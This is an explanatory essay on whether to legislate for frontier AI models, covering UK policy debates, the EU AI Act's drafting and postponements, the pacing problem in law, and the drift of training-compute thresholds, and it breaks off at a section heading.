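# Laws for frontier AI models: the risk of redundant rules and of hindering innovation

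## Frontier models and the case against legislating for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question without having been built specifically for any of those tasks. Some governments have passed laws that place duties on the companies developing frontier models, regardless of how customers later use them. The European Union did so in its AI Act. The United Kingdom has not yet passed such a law, and its ministers have been explaining why since 2023.

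*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to a public consultation, defines frontier AI models as those that can perform many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. A model can therefore drop out of the category when a rival releases a better one, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Anyone drafting a statute has to turn this changing standard into one that a company's lawyers can check.

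Few companies build these models, because training one takes enormous amounts of data, computing power and money. The British government asked seven frontier companies for their safety policies before an international AI safety summit in November 2023. Two years later Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had examined more than 30 of them. The developers she named were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

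Using a finished model is far easier than making one. The developer runs the model on large computers, and a customer's software sends it requests through a standard connection called an application programming interface. The customer adds its own documents, instructions and access controls, but the underlying ability comes from the developer.

Organisations with almost nothing else in common use OpenAI's models. In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that BBVA, a bank operating in 25 countries, would give ChatGPT to all 120,000 of its employees. BBVA's customers already had an assistant built on OpenAI models to help them manage cards and accounts. A month later OpenAI (2026) was supplying hospitals, including Boston Children's and Cedars-Sinai, with a version of ChatGPT for clinical and administrative work that ran on its GPT-5.2 models. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025)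 reported that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that Los Alamos shares with the other American nuclear weapons laboratories. The planned work there included studying how plutonium ages. The bank, the hospitals and the laboratory do not all run an identical version, but OpenAI did not have to invent a separate system for each field.

### Rules at development and rules at use

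A government can regulate how an AI model is developed or how it is used. A development rule might require the company to test a new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The duty would be the same whether the first customer was a bank or a school. A rule on use depends on the setting. A clothing retailer's customer-service chatbot needs little supervision, while a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients may need a great deal. The medicines regulator can require a manufacturer to withdraw an unsafe medical device from the market, whichever model it contains.

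Each approach puts the duty on someone who has only some of the relevant knowledge. A hospital knows its patients and procedures, but it did not train the model and may have no way to find a dangerous ability in it. The developer can look for that ability but cannot foresee every ward, trading desk or classroom where the model will be used.

Britain's preference for regulating AI at the point of use predates ChatGPT. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace it to the late 2010s, when parliamentary committees worried mainly about biased algorithms and social media and judged existing regulation sufficient. The government kept the policy even though by 2021 it had itself listed the drawbacks of working sector by sector, including contradictory approaches and overlapping mandates.

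### The 2023 white paper and the 2024 response

The fullest statement of the policy is DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of proposed policy) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published that March. Ministers argued that because the danger of an AI system depends on how people use it, sector regulators, the public bodies that each oversee one industry or area of law, were best placed to assess it. They said a new regulator for AI as a whole would cause confusion and would probably conflict with the work of existing regulators.

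Ministers were also wary of writing definitions into law, warning that rigid ones "can quickly become outdated and restrictive". The white paper therefore described AI by two broad traits, adaptivity and autonomy. An adaptive system learns patterns from data and can develop abilities its programmers did not envisage, while an autonomous system can act without continuous human control. On this view, new "rigid and onerous" legal requirements would burden firms and make it harder for the government to respond as the technology changed.

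Instead of proposing a statute, the government set out five principles for every regulator to apply within its own field. AI systems should work safely and reliably, companies should be suitably open about how the systems reach their results, and those results should be fair. Someone should also be accountable for each system, and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy. The principles had no legal force at first. Ministers expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to them later, but said they would not introduce that duty if the voluntary version worked.

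DSIT did not oppose rules as such. It reported complaints from industry that the existing patchwork of laws was creating uncertainty and holding back innovation, and it offered the principles partly as a remedy. It was less certain about large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. It concluded that specific action would be "premature", but also that these models were unlikely to fall within the remit of any single regulator. It suggested a possible legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

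By February 2024 that doubt had become a concession. DSIT still thought it better to regulate use for the large majority of AI systems, but it now made what it called a "pro-innovation case" for binding duties on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. It said that many British regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against those developers, and that the organisations using a model might be badly placed to spot or fix its faults.

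The response illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a model that a foreign developer had trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, the accountancy firm, which used the tool, will usually be liable, and the software company will be liable only in limited circumstances. The developer, whose data caused the problem, is the hardest of the three to hold liable. The same flaw could at the same time affect a hospital overseen by a different regulator.

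The concession did not lead to a bill. DSIT warned that rules made too soon could miss the real risks, "quickly become out of date, or stifle innovation". Before legislating, ministers wanted to be satisfied that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that voluntary commitments and current legal powers could not address the risks, and that a binding rule would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. None of these conditions set a numerical threshold or a deadline, so a government could keep finding them unmet indefinitely.

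### Three separate claims

That warning combines several objections, as people on both sides of the argument tend to do. At least three are distinct: that a frontier-model law will be outdated, that it will duplicate existing rules, and that it will slow innovation. They depend on different facts, so one can be true while the others are false.

A law is outdated when its definitions, triggers or duties no longer match the technology or its risks. To show that this has happened, a critic would need to point to a legal threshold that covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones, or to a compulsory test that no longer detects anything useful. A defender would look for definitions that still cover the right companies after several generations of models, or amendments made before the mismatch did any damage. Rapid AI progress alone does not show that a law will become outdated, because that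 also depends on what the law requires. A duty to run one named test may be useless in two years, but a duty to assess severe risks and report the results could remain useful through many changes of technique. The white paper's remark about rigid definitions is a good argument against putting them in a statute, but a much weaker argument against statutes in general.

Each proposed duty should be checked separately for redundancy, by asking whether another rule already requires the same thing of the same company at the same stage. Data protection law already binds a developer that handles personal data, so a second privacy duty might well be redundant. It is harder to find an existing equivalent for a duty to test models before release. The government's own Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found in 2024 that developers of the most capable systems "currently face the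 least clear legal responsibilities", which counts against the claim that a testing duty would be redundant.

If a company already voluntarily publishes a safety framework (a written account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does if it finds them), a law requiring one may change nothing for that company at first. The law would still stop the company from abandoning its framework in a bad year, and it would bind competitors that never had one. Whether that counts as duplication depends on how much one trusts companies to keep their frameworks voluntarily.

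The claim about innovation is the hardest to test, because it needs a comparison with what would have happened without the law. Useful evidence would compare product delays, staff time lost to compliance, or investment moved elsewhere with the experience of similar firms that the law did not cover. A finding of no difference would count against the claim. So would a rise in adoption because customers had more confidence in what they were buying, and DSIT itself maintained that product safety legislation had increased innovation towards safer products. A company's forecast that a rule will ruin it and a politician's assurance that it will do no harm are both weak evidence. The effects could also differ considerably between a law confined to a handful of very large developers and one covering every business that uses AI.

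The objections are also in some tension with each other. A law that only repeats what developers already do may waste their time on paperwork, but it can hardly halt research. An outdated threshold might cover no developers, in which case the law imposes little burden but protects nobody. The objections also call for different remedies. A law that goes out of date needs a quick amendment process, one that duplicates an older rule should accept compliance with that rule, and one that burdens the wrong firms needs a narrower scope.

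### Who makes these claims, and who disputes them

The change of government in July 2024 made legislation look likely, because Labour had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025 the minister Lord Vallance told the Lords that the government remained committed to legislation and wanted its approach to be "future-proofed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). By July he was saying that it would be "very wrong" to rush a wider AI bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and no bill followed. In a debate in January 2026 one speaker used the innovation argument against the delay, saying that firms had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed without being told what they were, which was "not the way to encourage growth" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

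The Lords briefly debated the subject again on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By then, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers were describing the government's commitment to legislate as dropped or abandoned. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, asked about the case for a cross-sector AI bill. He said it was false that a country must choose between regulation and innovation, and cited telecommunications, where he believed regulation had enabled British business. Lord Young of Acton, also a Conservative, replied that more regulation was the last thing a growing sector needed. He argued that compliance costs would favour incumbents with large legal departments over "scrappy upstarts".

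Lord Young's point has some force against the economy-wide bill that Lord Holmes wanted, but much less against a law confined to frontier developers, since few upstarts train frontier models. Speakers confused the two proposals through much of the debate.

Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked for the narrower law. His example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack abilities, which the company had given to selected partners but withheld from the public. He said that another developer might not be so careful, and that the country could not rely on private companies to do the right thing. Lord Young had concluded the opposite from the same model, because Anthropic had submitted it to AISI for a safety evaluation. To him, this showed that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. One company's conduct on one occasion is weak evidence that companies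 in general have this incentive. It does show that voluntary testing can happen, but Lord Watson had not denied that, and his concern was about companies that decline to take part.

Speaking for the Conservative front bench, Lord Markham described AI as a "winner-takes-all world" and argued that rules would hold Britain back unless every country, and every terrorist group, accepted the same ones. He preferred to make each regulator responsible for AI in its own area. Yet he also said that dangerous knowledge about biological weapons needs controls, and developers can test a model for that knowledge before any sector regulator has a product to examine.

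Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, maintained that AI should be regulated at the point of use. She said that AI has a wide range of applications, that regulators understand their own sectors, and that existing laws such as the Online Safety Act already apply to some of it. In legal services, she argued, a single AI regulator would risk duplicating the functions of existing bodies. Lord Holmes asked what happens in a domain that has no competent regulator. Baroness Lloyd's reply assumed that each market has a regulator. She said that consistency is not always the most important principle, and that each market's regulator is well placed to apply its own statutory duties.

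## How an AI law falls behind while it is being made and applied

Much of the gap between an AI law and the technology it regulates opens before any company has to obey the law. Warnings that such a law will soon be out of date tend to assume that the technology overtakes it after it is finished.

Officials draft a proposal around the systems they know, and a new kind of system may appear before they finish. Legislators then negotiate the text for months or years. They can add to it but rarely start again, so the original categories tend to survive even when the most capable systems no longer fit them. Once the law has passed, developers may change how they build and test models while standards bodies and regulators are still writing the technical detail. By the time a regulator can impose its first fine, the leading companies, the way they release models and the most serious risks may all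 differ from what legislators had in mind.

The European Union's AI Act took more than five years to pass through these stages. The table lists its main dates and some of the most capable models at the time of each.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| December 2022 | Council's position | OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the new ChatGPT |
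| June 2023 | Parliament's position | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | GPT-4; Google had just announced Gemini |
| July 2024 | Publication | OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins | Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5 series |

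### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council General Approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. The proposal sorted AI uses by risk, from unacceptable to limited, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how the Council and Parliament later added one.

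The technology already existed before the drafters finished. OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 to selected developers since June 2020, and it could translate, summarise and write simple programs. The drafters had trouble classifying such a model because their scheme sorted systems by purpose, and the model had no particular purpose.

The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. It added a new section on AI systems with many different uses. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so ChatGPT's success can hardly have prompted the change. Parliament went further in June 2023. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* linked Parliament's amendments to the rapid growth of foundation models, which are large models that other companies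 adapt to their own products.

In November 2023, Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) described how a dispute over the late addition of rules for foundation models could jeopardise the whole Act. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. Negotiators had one final round of talks in December before the Council presidency changed hands, and European elections were due the following summer. They settled the dispute within the first 22 hours of those talks, and Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. They reached agreement on the whole Act on 9 December.

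The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). That was five years and three months after the original proposal, and about three years and eight months after the Council's first text on general-purpose AI.

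In September 2024, two months after the EU AI Act was published, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers could now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it is used, as well as by training it with more compute. The legislators had already agreed to presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

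Even so, the chapter covers the right companies. Parliament's researchers, writing in October 2026, could describe it as applying to OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models without stretching the definition. The delay instead did harm by letting companies develop the most capable models for years with no enforceable EU duty. In *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, the Brazilian legal scholar João Pedro Favaretto Salvador (2026) distinguishes regulatory lag, which is a process, from obsolescence, which is the condition of a particular rule. On that distinction, the general-purpose chapter was late, but its central definition was not obsolete.

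### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Act's rules on high-risk systems ran into a different problem, because the legislature finished its work before the people writing the technical detail had finished theirs. The rules are not a frontier-model law, since they govern particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or acting as a safety component in a medical device, but they illustrate how a law can be passed before its technical detail is ready.

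Legislators wrote the duties for high-risk systems in broad terms. A provider must, for example, manage risks and make its system suitably accurate and robust. Under EU product law, companies usually rely on harmonised standards to determine what counts as suitable. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it has met the corresponding duty. A provider can comply without following a standard, but it must then interpret the duty itself and be ready to defend that interpretation.

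In May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for it. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a revised deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management systems, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament.

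The European Union's rules for AI in uses such as recruitment and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Legislators concluded that keeping the original timetable was not worth the extra compliance costs. They did not cite advances in AI as a reason for the postponement.

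The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed delays instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the EU will face the same problem if the standards committees, which had fourteen months left in October 2026, are late again.

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the deadline it removed. By then, a company preparing to meet that deadline would have done much of the work.

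Meanwhile, the timetable for the general-purpose rules did not change, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) pointed out. These rules had no harmonised standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers could follow a code of practice instead, but this does not give them the same presumption of compliance. Missing standards probably do the most damage when a law covers thousands of varied firms. When it covers only a few frontier developers, they can argue about an unclear duty directly with the regulator.

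One part of the 2026 amendment responded to a change in technology. The original Act banned eight practices from February 2025, but not "nudification" apps, which generate fake intimate images of real people. Legislators added a ninth ban within about two years of the Act's adoption, citing the widespread use of such systems since then. The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it as taking effect in December 2026. Criminal law already covered some of this conduct, so victims had some protection in the meantime.

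### The Online Safety Act as a warning

In late October 2023 Viscount Camrose, then the UK minister for AI, said that the government could not regulate AI at the pace of the Online Safety Bill, because "things will have moved on a little bit in six years" (PoliticsHome, *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*).

Six years is correct if one counts from the government's first policy paper. Carnegie UK, a charity whose work on a "duty of care" for online platforms influenced the government, dates that paper to October 2017, and the Online Safety Bill became law on 26 October 2023. (PoliticsHome traced the bill to David Cameron's time in office, but he resigned in 2016, before that paper.) Parliament accounts for less of the delay than the comparison implies. The government published a white paper in April 2019 and a draft bill in May 2021, and introduced the bill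 on 17 March 2022, according to Kennedys' *Online Safety Bill*. Parliament took nineteen months to pass it, after four years and five months of consultations, drafts and changes of minister. Carnegie's timeline names four heads of the responsible department by February 2020.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, also could not enforce the main duties as soon as the bill became law, because it first had to consult on codes and guidance. Tech Policy Press reported that Ofcom opened the first of four major consultations on 9 November 2023 and planned to spread the work over eighteen months. These compulsory consultations and their long timescales delayed the main duties, according to *A guide to the OSA and its implementation* (2025). Platforms came under a legal duty to protect users from illegal content on 17 March 2025, according to the government's *Online Safety Act* page. That was almost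 seven and a half years after the first policy paper.

Camrose was therefore right about the pace, and if anything understated it. The conclusion about AI legislation is less well supported. The government spent most of the time deciding what it wanted, before there was a bill, and could have moved much faster if it had already known. Slaughter and May's *Online Safety Act becomes law, but with phased entry into force* also records complaints that the bill was excessively long, incoherent and a threat to free expression and privacy. A law requiring a few developers to test their models might avoid such disputes.

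Camrose instead wanted "very, very targeted regulation", produced whenever the evidence required it. This would avoid a single enormous bill, but each measure that needed legislation would have to get its own place in the parliamentary timetable. Camrose also wanted policymakers to wait for "measurable, observable evidence" instead of acting on concerns about what might happen, but for a severe risk, that evidence might appear only when the harm occurs.

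### The pacing problem and its critics

Technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. As a result, some problems fall under rules written for older conditions and others under no rules at all. Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, has written that rapid progress would probably make regulations obsolete "before their ink dried", a line Salvador quotes in a review of 62 works on obsolete law.

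The earliest of those works dates from 1930. Writers of that period worried mostly about old statutes that nobody had repealed. Since 2000, most have worried about technology rules that soon become outdated. They argue that legislators find new technology hard to understand and forecast, and that each advance helps to produce the next. Legislatures can also deal with only a small share of possible issues in any session.

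In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) objects to the image of a race between law and technology because it treats them as two things whose progress could be measured on one scale. An earlier article by Bennett Moses, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, argues that most inventions do not require the law to catch up. Existing law governs what people do whatever tools they use. For example, it is murder to kill someone whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device.

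On this view, anyone who complains that the law is behind should name the defect. A new activity may need special rules, or it may be unclear how an existing rule applies to it. An existing rule may also cover too much or too little, or it may have lost its justification. Bennett Moses's later *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) concerns the problems of making "technology" itself the target of regulation. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Crootof and Ard similarly deny that new technologies are exceptional, since any technology can raise legal uncertainties as people find new uses for it.

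There is still a case for a frontier-model law despite these criticisms, and answering them makes it stronger. Supporters have to name a gap in existing law, such as the lack of a duty to test models before release, instead of pointing to how fast AI is advancing.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects more broadly that legislators cannot forecast technology reliably, and that early intervention brings biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. It concludes that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". The point about forecasting is persuasive against statutes that depend on a prediction, but much less so against a duty on developers to find out what their own models can do, because Parliament would not have to predict those capabilities.

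An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that once a law passes, companies reorganise their business around it, the compliance industry gains an interest in keeping it, and inertia preserves it even if it was badly designed. The AI Act is a partial counterexample, since the EU amended it within two years of its entry into force. But the amendment mostly postponed or eased duties that businesses had complained about, so it is poor evidence that legislators would be as quick to tighten a rule that had become too weak.

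### Three ways of becoming outdated

Salvador defines an obsolete rule as one whose assumptions no longer hold because circumstances have changed, making it less likely to do mostly good. Several assumptions behind a law on AI models can fail in this way.

The definition may miss new systems. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes. As Bennett Moses points out, the Act provided no compensation for the vast amount of music that people later copied over the internet. Similarly, American wiretapping law protected messages in transit, but a court held that it did not protect e-mails stored on a computer that the Secret Service had seized. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have had the same weakness if negotiators had not changed it.

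A duty may also suit only an old way of building or releasing a product. New York requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which makes little sense in a car that steers itself. Similarly, a compulsory safety test on the day before an AI model's release suits a model that the developer finishes, sells and leaves alone, but is much less suitable if the developer alters the model every few weeks or has its own staff use it for months before any customer sees it. The law would still cover the model and the developer could comply in full, but the test would come at the wrong time.

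Sometimes a law's definition and the duty it imposes both work as intended, but the risk has moved elsewhere. In the 1840s American courts made railway workers bear much of the risk of injury at work, partly on the theory that workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Power brakes and automatic couplers undermined that theory, because railway companies could now save many lives by buying equipment, but the companies had little legal reason to buy it. Only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes, and Congress made safety equipment compulsory in 1893. A frontier-model law could fail in a comparable way if small, cheap models acquired dangerous abilities. The largest developers would still test their models diligently, but the danger would come from companies the law didn't cover.

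### Do general duties last longer?

Supporters of frontier-model laws reply that the statute should contain only general duties, such as assessing and mitigating severe risks and reporting serious incidents, and leave it to others to keep the details current. The EU's duties on systemic-risk models broadly follow this pattern.

Bennett Moses tested the same idea on car brakes. A law could require every new vehicle to have anti-lock brakes, but that would exclude other brakes that worked equally well. A law requiring vehicles to stop within a certain distance on a wet road would treat all existing brakes fairly, but it would penalise a future car that stops slowly yet detects hazards so early that it never hits anything. A rule against harmful collisions would accommodate that car, but it would go out of date if someone invented a vehicle that did not travel on roads. The only rule certain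 never to go out of date would be something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", which would not lead any manufacturer to design a safer car. Bennett Moses therefore advises legislators to aim for the most general goal that still works in practice.

AI rules can likewise range from narrow to broad. A law could require a single named test, a test of whether a model gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, or, more broadly, an assessment of severe risks. The broadest duty should last longest, but a developer and a regulator might disagree completely about whether a given test had satisfied it. Brad Greenberg, a legal scholar quoted by Lawfare, found this trade-off in copyright law, where neutral wording seemed to keep the law from becoming obsolete but often left it too general to suit new technologies.

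European experience partly confirms the supporters' claim. Broad wording kept the AI Act's core duties on risk and accuracy current, and legislators retained them when they postponed the high-risk rules. But companies had to wait for standards to explain what those duties required. The first standard took 41 months from the Commission's request, slightly longer than the Act took to get from proposal to publication.

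The ban on nudification systems handles this somewhat better. If a system was not designed to produce such images but foreseeably can, its provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals list refusal training and output filters only as examples, and make adequacy depend on the state of the art. A provider therefore cannot justify an obsolete filter by citing an old list, and legislators need not amend the Act whenever a better filter appears. Providers will still be unsure what is adequate until regulators or courts have decided some cases.

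Bennett Moses proposes that the legislature set a fairly general goal and leave the operating rules to an agency with technical experts, which can usually revise them faster. But the agency's powers can also become outdated, since an agency with power over "vehicles" has none over some later means of transport. The approach also works only if the body that writes the details is quicker than the legislature, and CEN and CENELEC, which had that job for the AI Act's high-risk rules, were not quicker.

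## Computing-power thresholds and why they drift

The number that determines which models a frontier-model law covers is the detail most likely to need revising. In the EU and the United States, it has usually been a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A model above the threshold, or its developer, falls under the law. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American figure is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced 10^26 operations in October 2023 as the point at which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators have kept using the figure.

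*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach the EU threshold and ten years to reach the American one.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators worry about what a model can do, but a law that covers models based on their dangerous abilities could apply too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may already have stolen it. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, because a large training run ties up thousands of expensive chips for months and they plan it in detail.

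Training compute is also somewhat related to ability. As developers use more of it, their models' prediction errors fall along a fairly regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A model that makes fewer errors is usually more able, and a more able model can usually do more harm. These relationships are all imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still prefer it to a benchmark score, because a developer could hold down a score without making the model much weaker, whereas cutting compute normally makes the model less able.

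In principle, outsiders can check how much computing power a developer used. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer knows how many it supplied and for how long, without seeing the developer's data or designs. In practice, the EU and American rules have relied on companies to report their own totals, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

A high threshold also exempts small firms without a separate rule about company size, which CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* counts as an advantage for competition. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. These 2024 figures assume low rental prices and exclude the cost of staff and failed experiments.

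### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter.

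DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and published both numbers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. N counts only the parameters used to process each token, which are a small share of V3's 671 billion. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place V3 well over the EU threshold.

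The table compares V3 with three leading models of the time. The compute figures for those three are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models. DeepSeek published the scores with V3.

| Model | Training compute | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 42.0% |
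| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 88.6% | 73.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.2% | 74.6% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 88.3% | 78.3% | 50.8% |

V3 matched or beat Llama on these tests with less than a tenth of the compute. The comparison with GPT-4o and Claude is weaker, because their developers did not publish the two numbers and Epoch AI inferred their compute largely from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, by a factor of 4.6, since that model was also unusually good for its compute.

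A more recent example is GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, twice V3's total but still under the EU threshold. This estimate excludes any computing power used in later stages of training.

### Bigger budgets push more models over the line

Developers have been increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold every year, so a fixed threshold that at first covers only a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones too.

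*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that about 20 models were above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number at about 30 by April 2025, including two above 10^26. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models above the EU threshold and another 22 that might be. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens more would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

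To forecast how many models will exceed each threshold, Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing power available for AI, with a central estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

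They expect 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% chance that the number lies between 103 and 306. They expect 81 above 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so they support each other less than they seem to.

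Neither forecast shows how many companies the law will cover. One developer may release several large models, and the EU does not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire its own duties, and the forecasts leave such companies out. If most of the 165 models come from a dozen large companies, the effect on small firms will be slight, though officials would still have to supervise all 165.

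Falling prices could also bring smaller firms under the rules. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $2 million in 2028.

### Better methods bring the same ability under it

Developers keep getting the same performance from less compute by using cleaner data, better model designs and more efficient training. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. On that estimate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months, so an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2024 would have taken 10^25 by April 2026.

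The eight-month figure is the middle of a range from about five to fourteen months, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. Later work also disputes whether the rate applies to all models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains since 2012 to changes that help far more at large scale than at small, and concluded that small models had progressed much more slowly than people had assumed. If so, dangerous abilities will reach models trained with little computing power later than the eight-month figure implies. DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, suggests that large jumps can still happen.

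A fixed threshold can therefore become too low and too high at once. In 2028 it may cover dozens of unremarkable models while missing one trained with less compute that has the abilities that worried legislators in 2023. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving a threshold in each direction, and the choice depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to supervise whichever developers are furthest ahead, the threshold should rise with their budgets, but if it is meant to find every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU figure to 10^26, which makes sense for the first purpose but would harm the second.

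Some of the drift would disappear if the law defined its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computing power would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, a number steady enough for officials to plan around. But a developer could no longer be sure before training whether its model would be covered, since a rival's larger run might raise the threshold. A model might also drop out of the category while remaining just as dangerous.

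### What training compute misses

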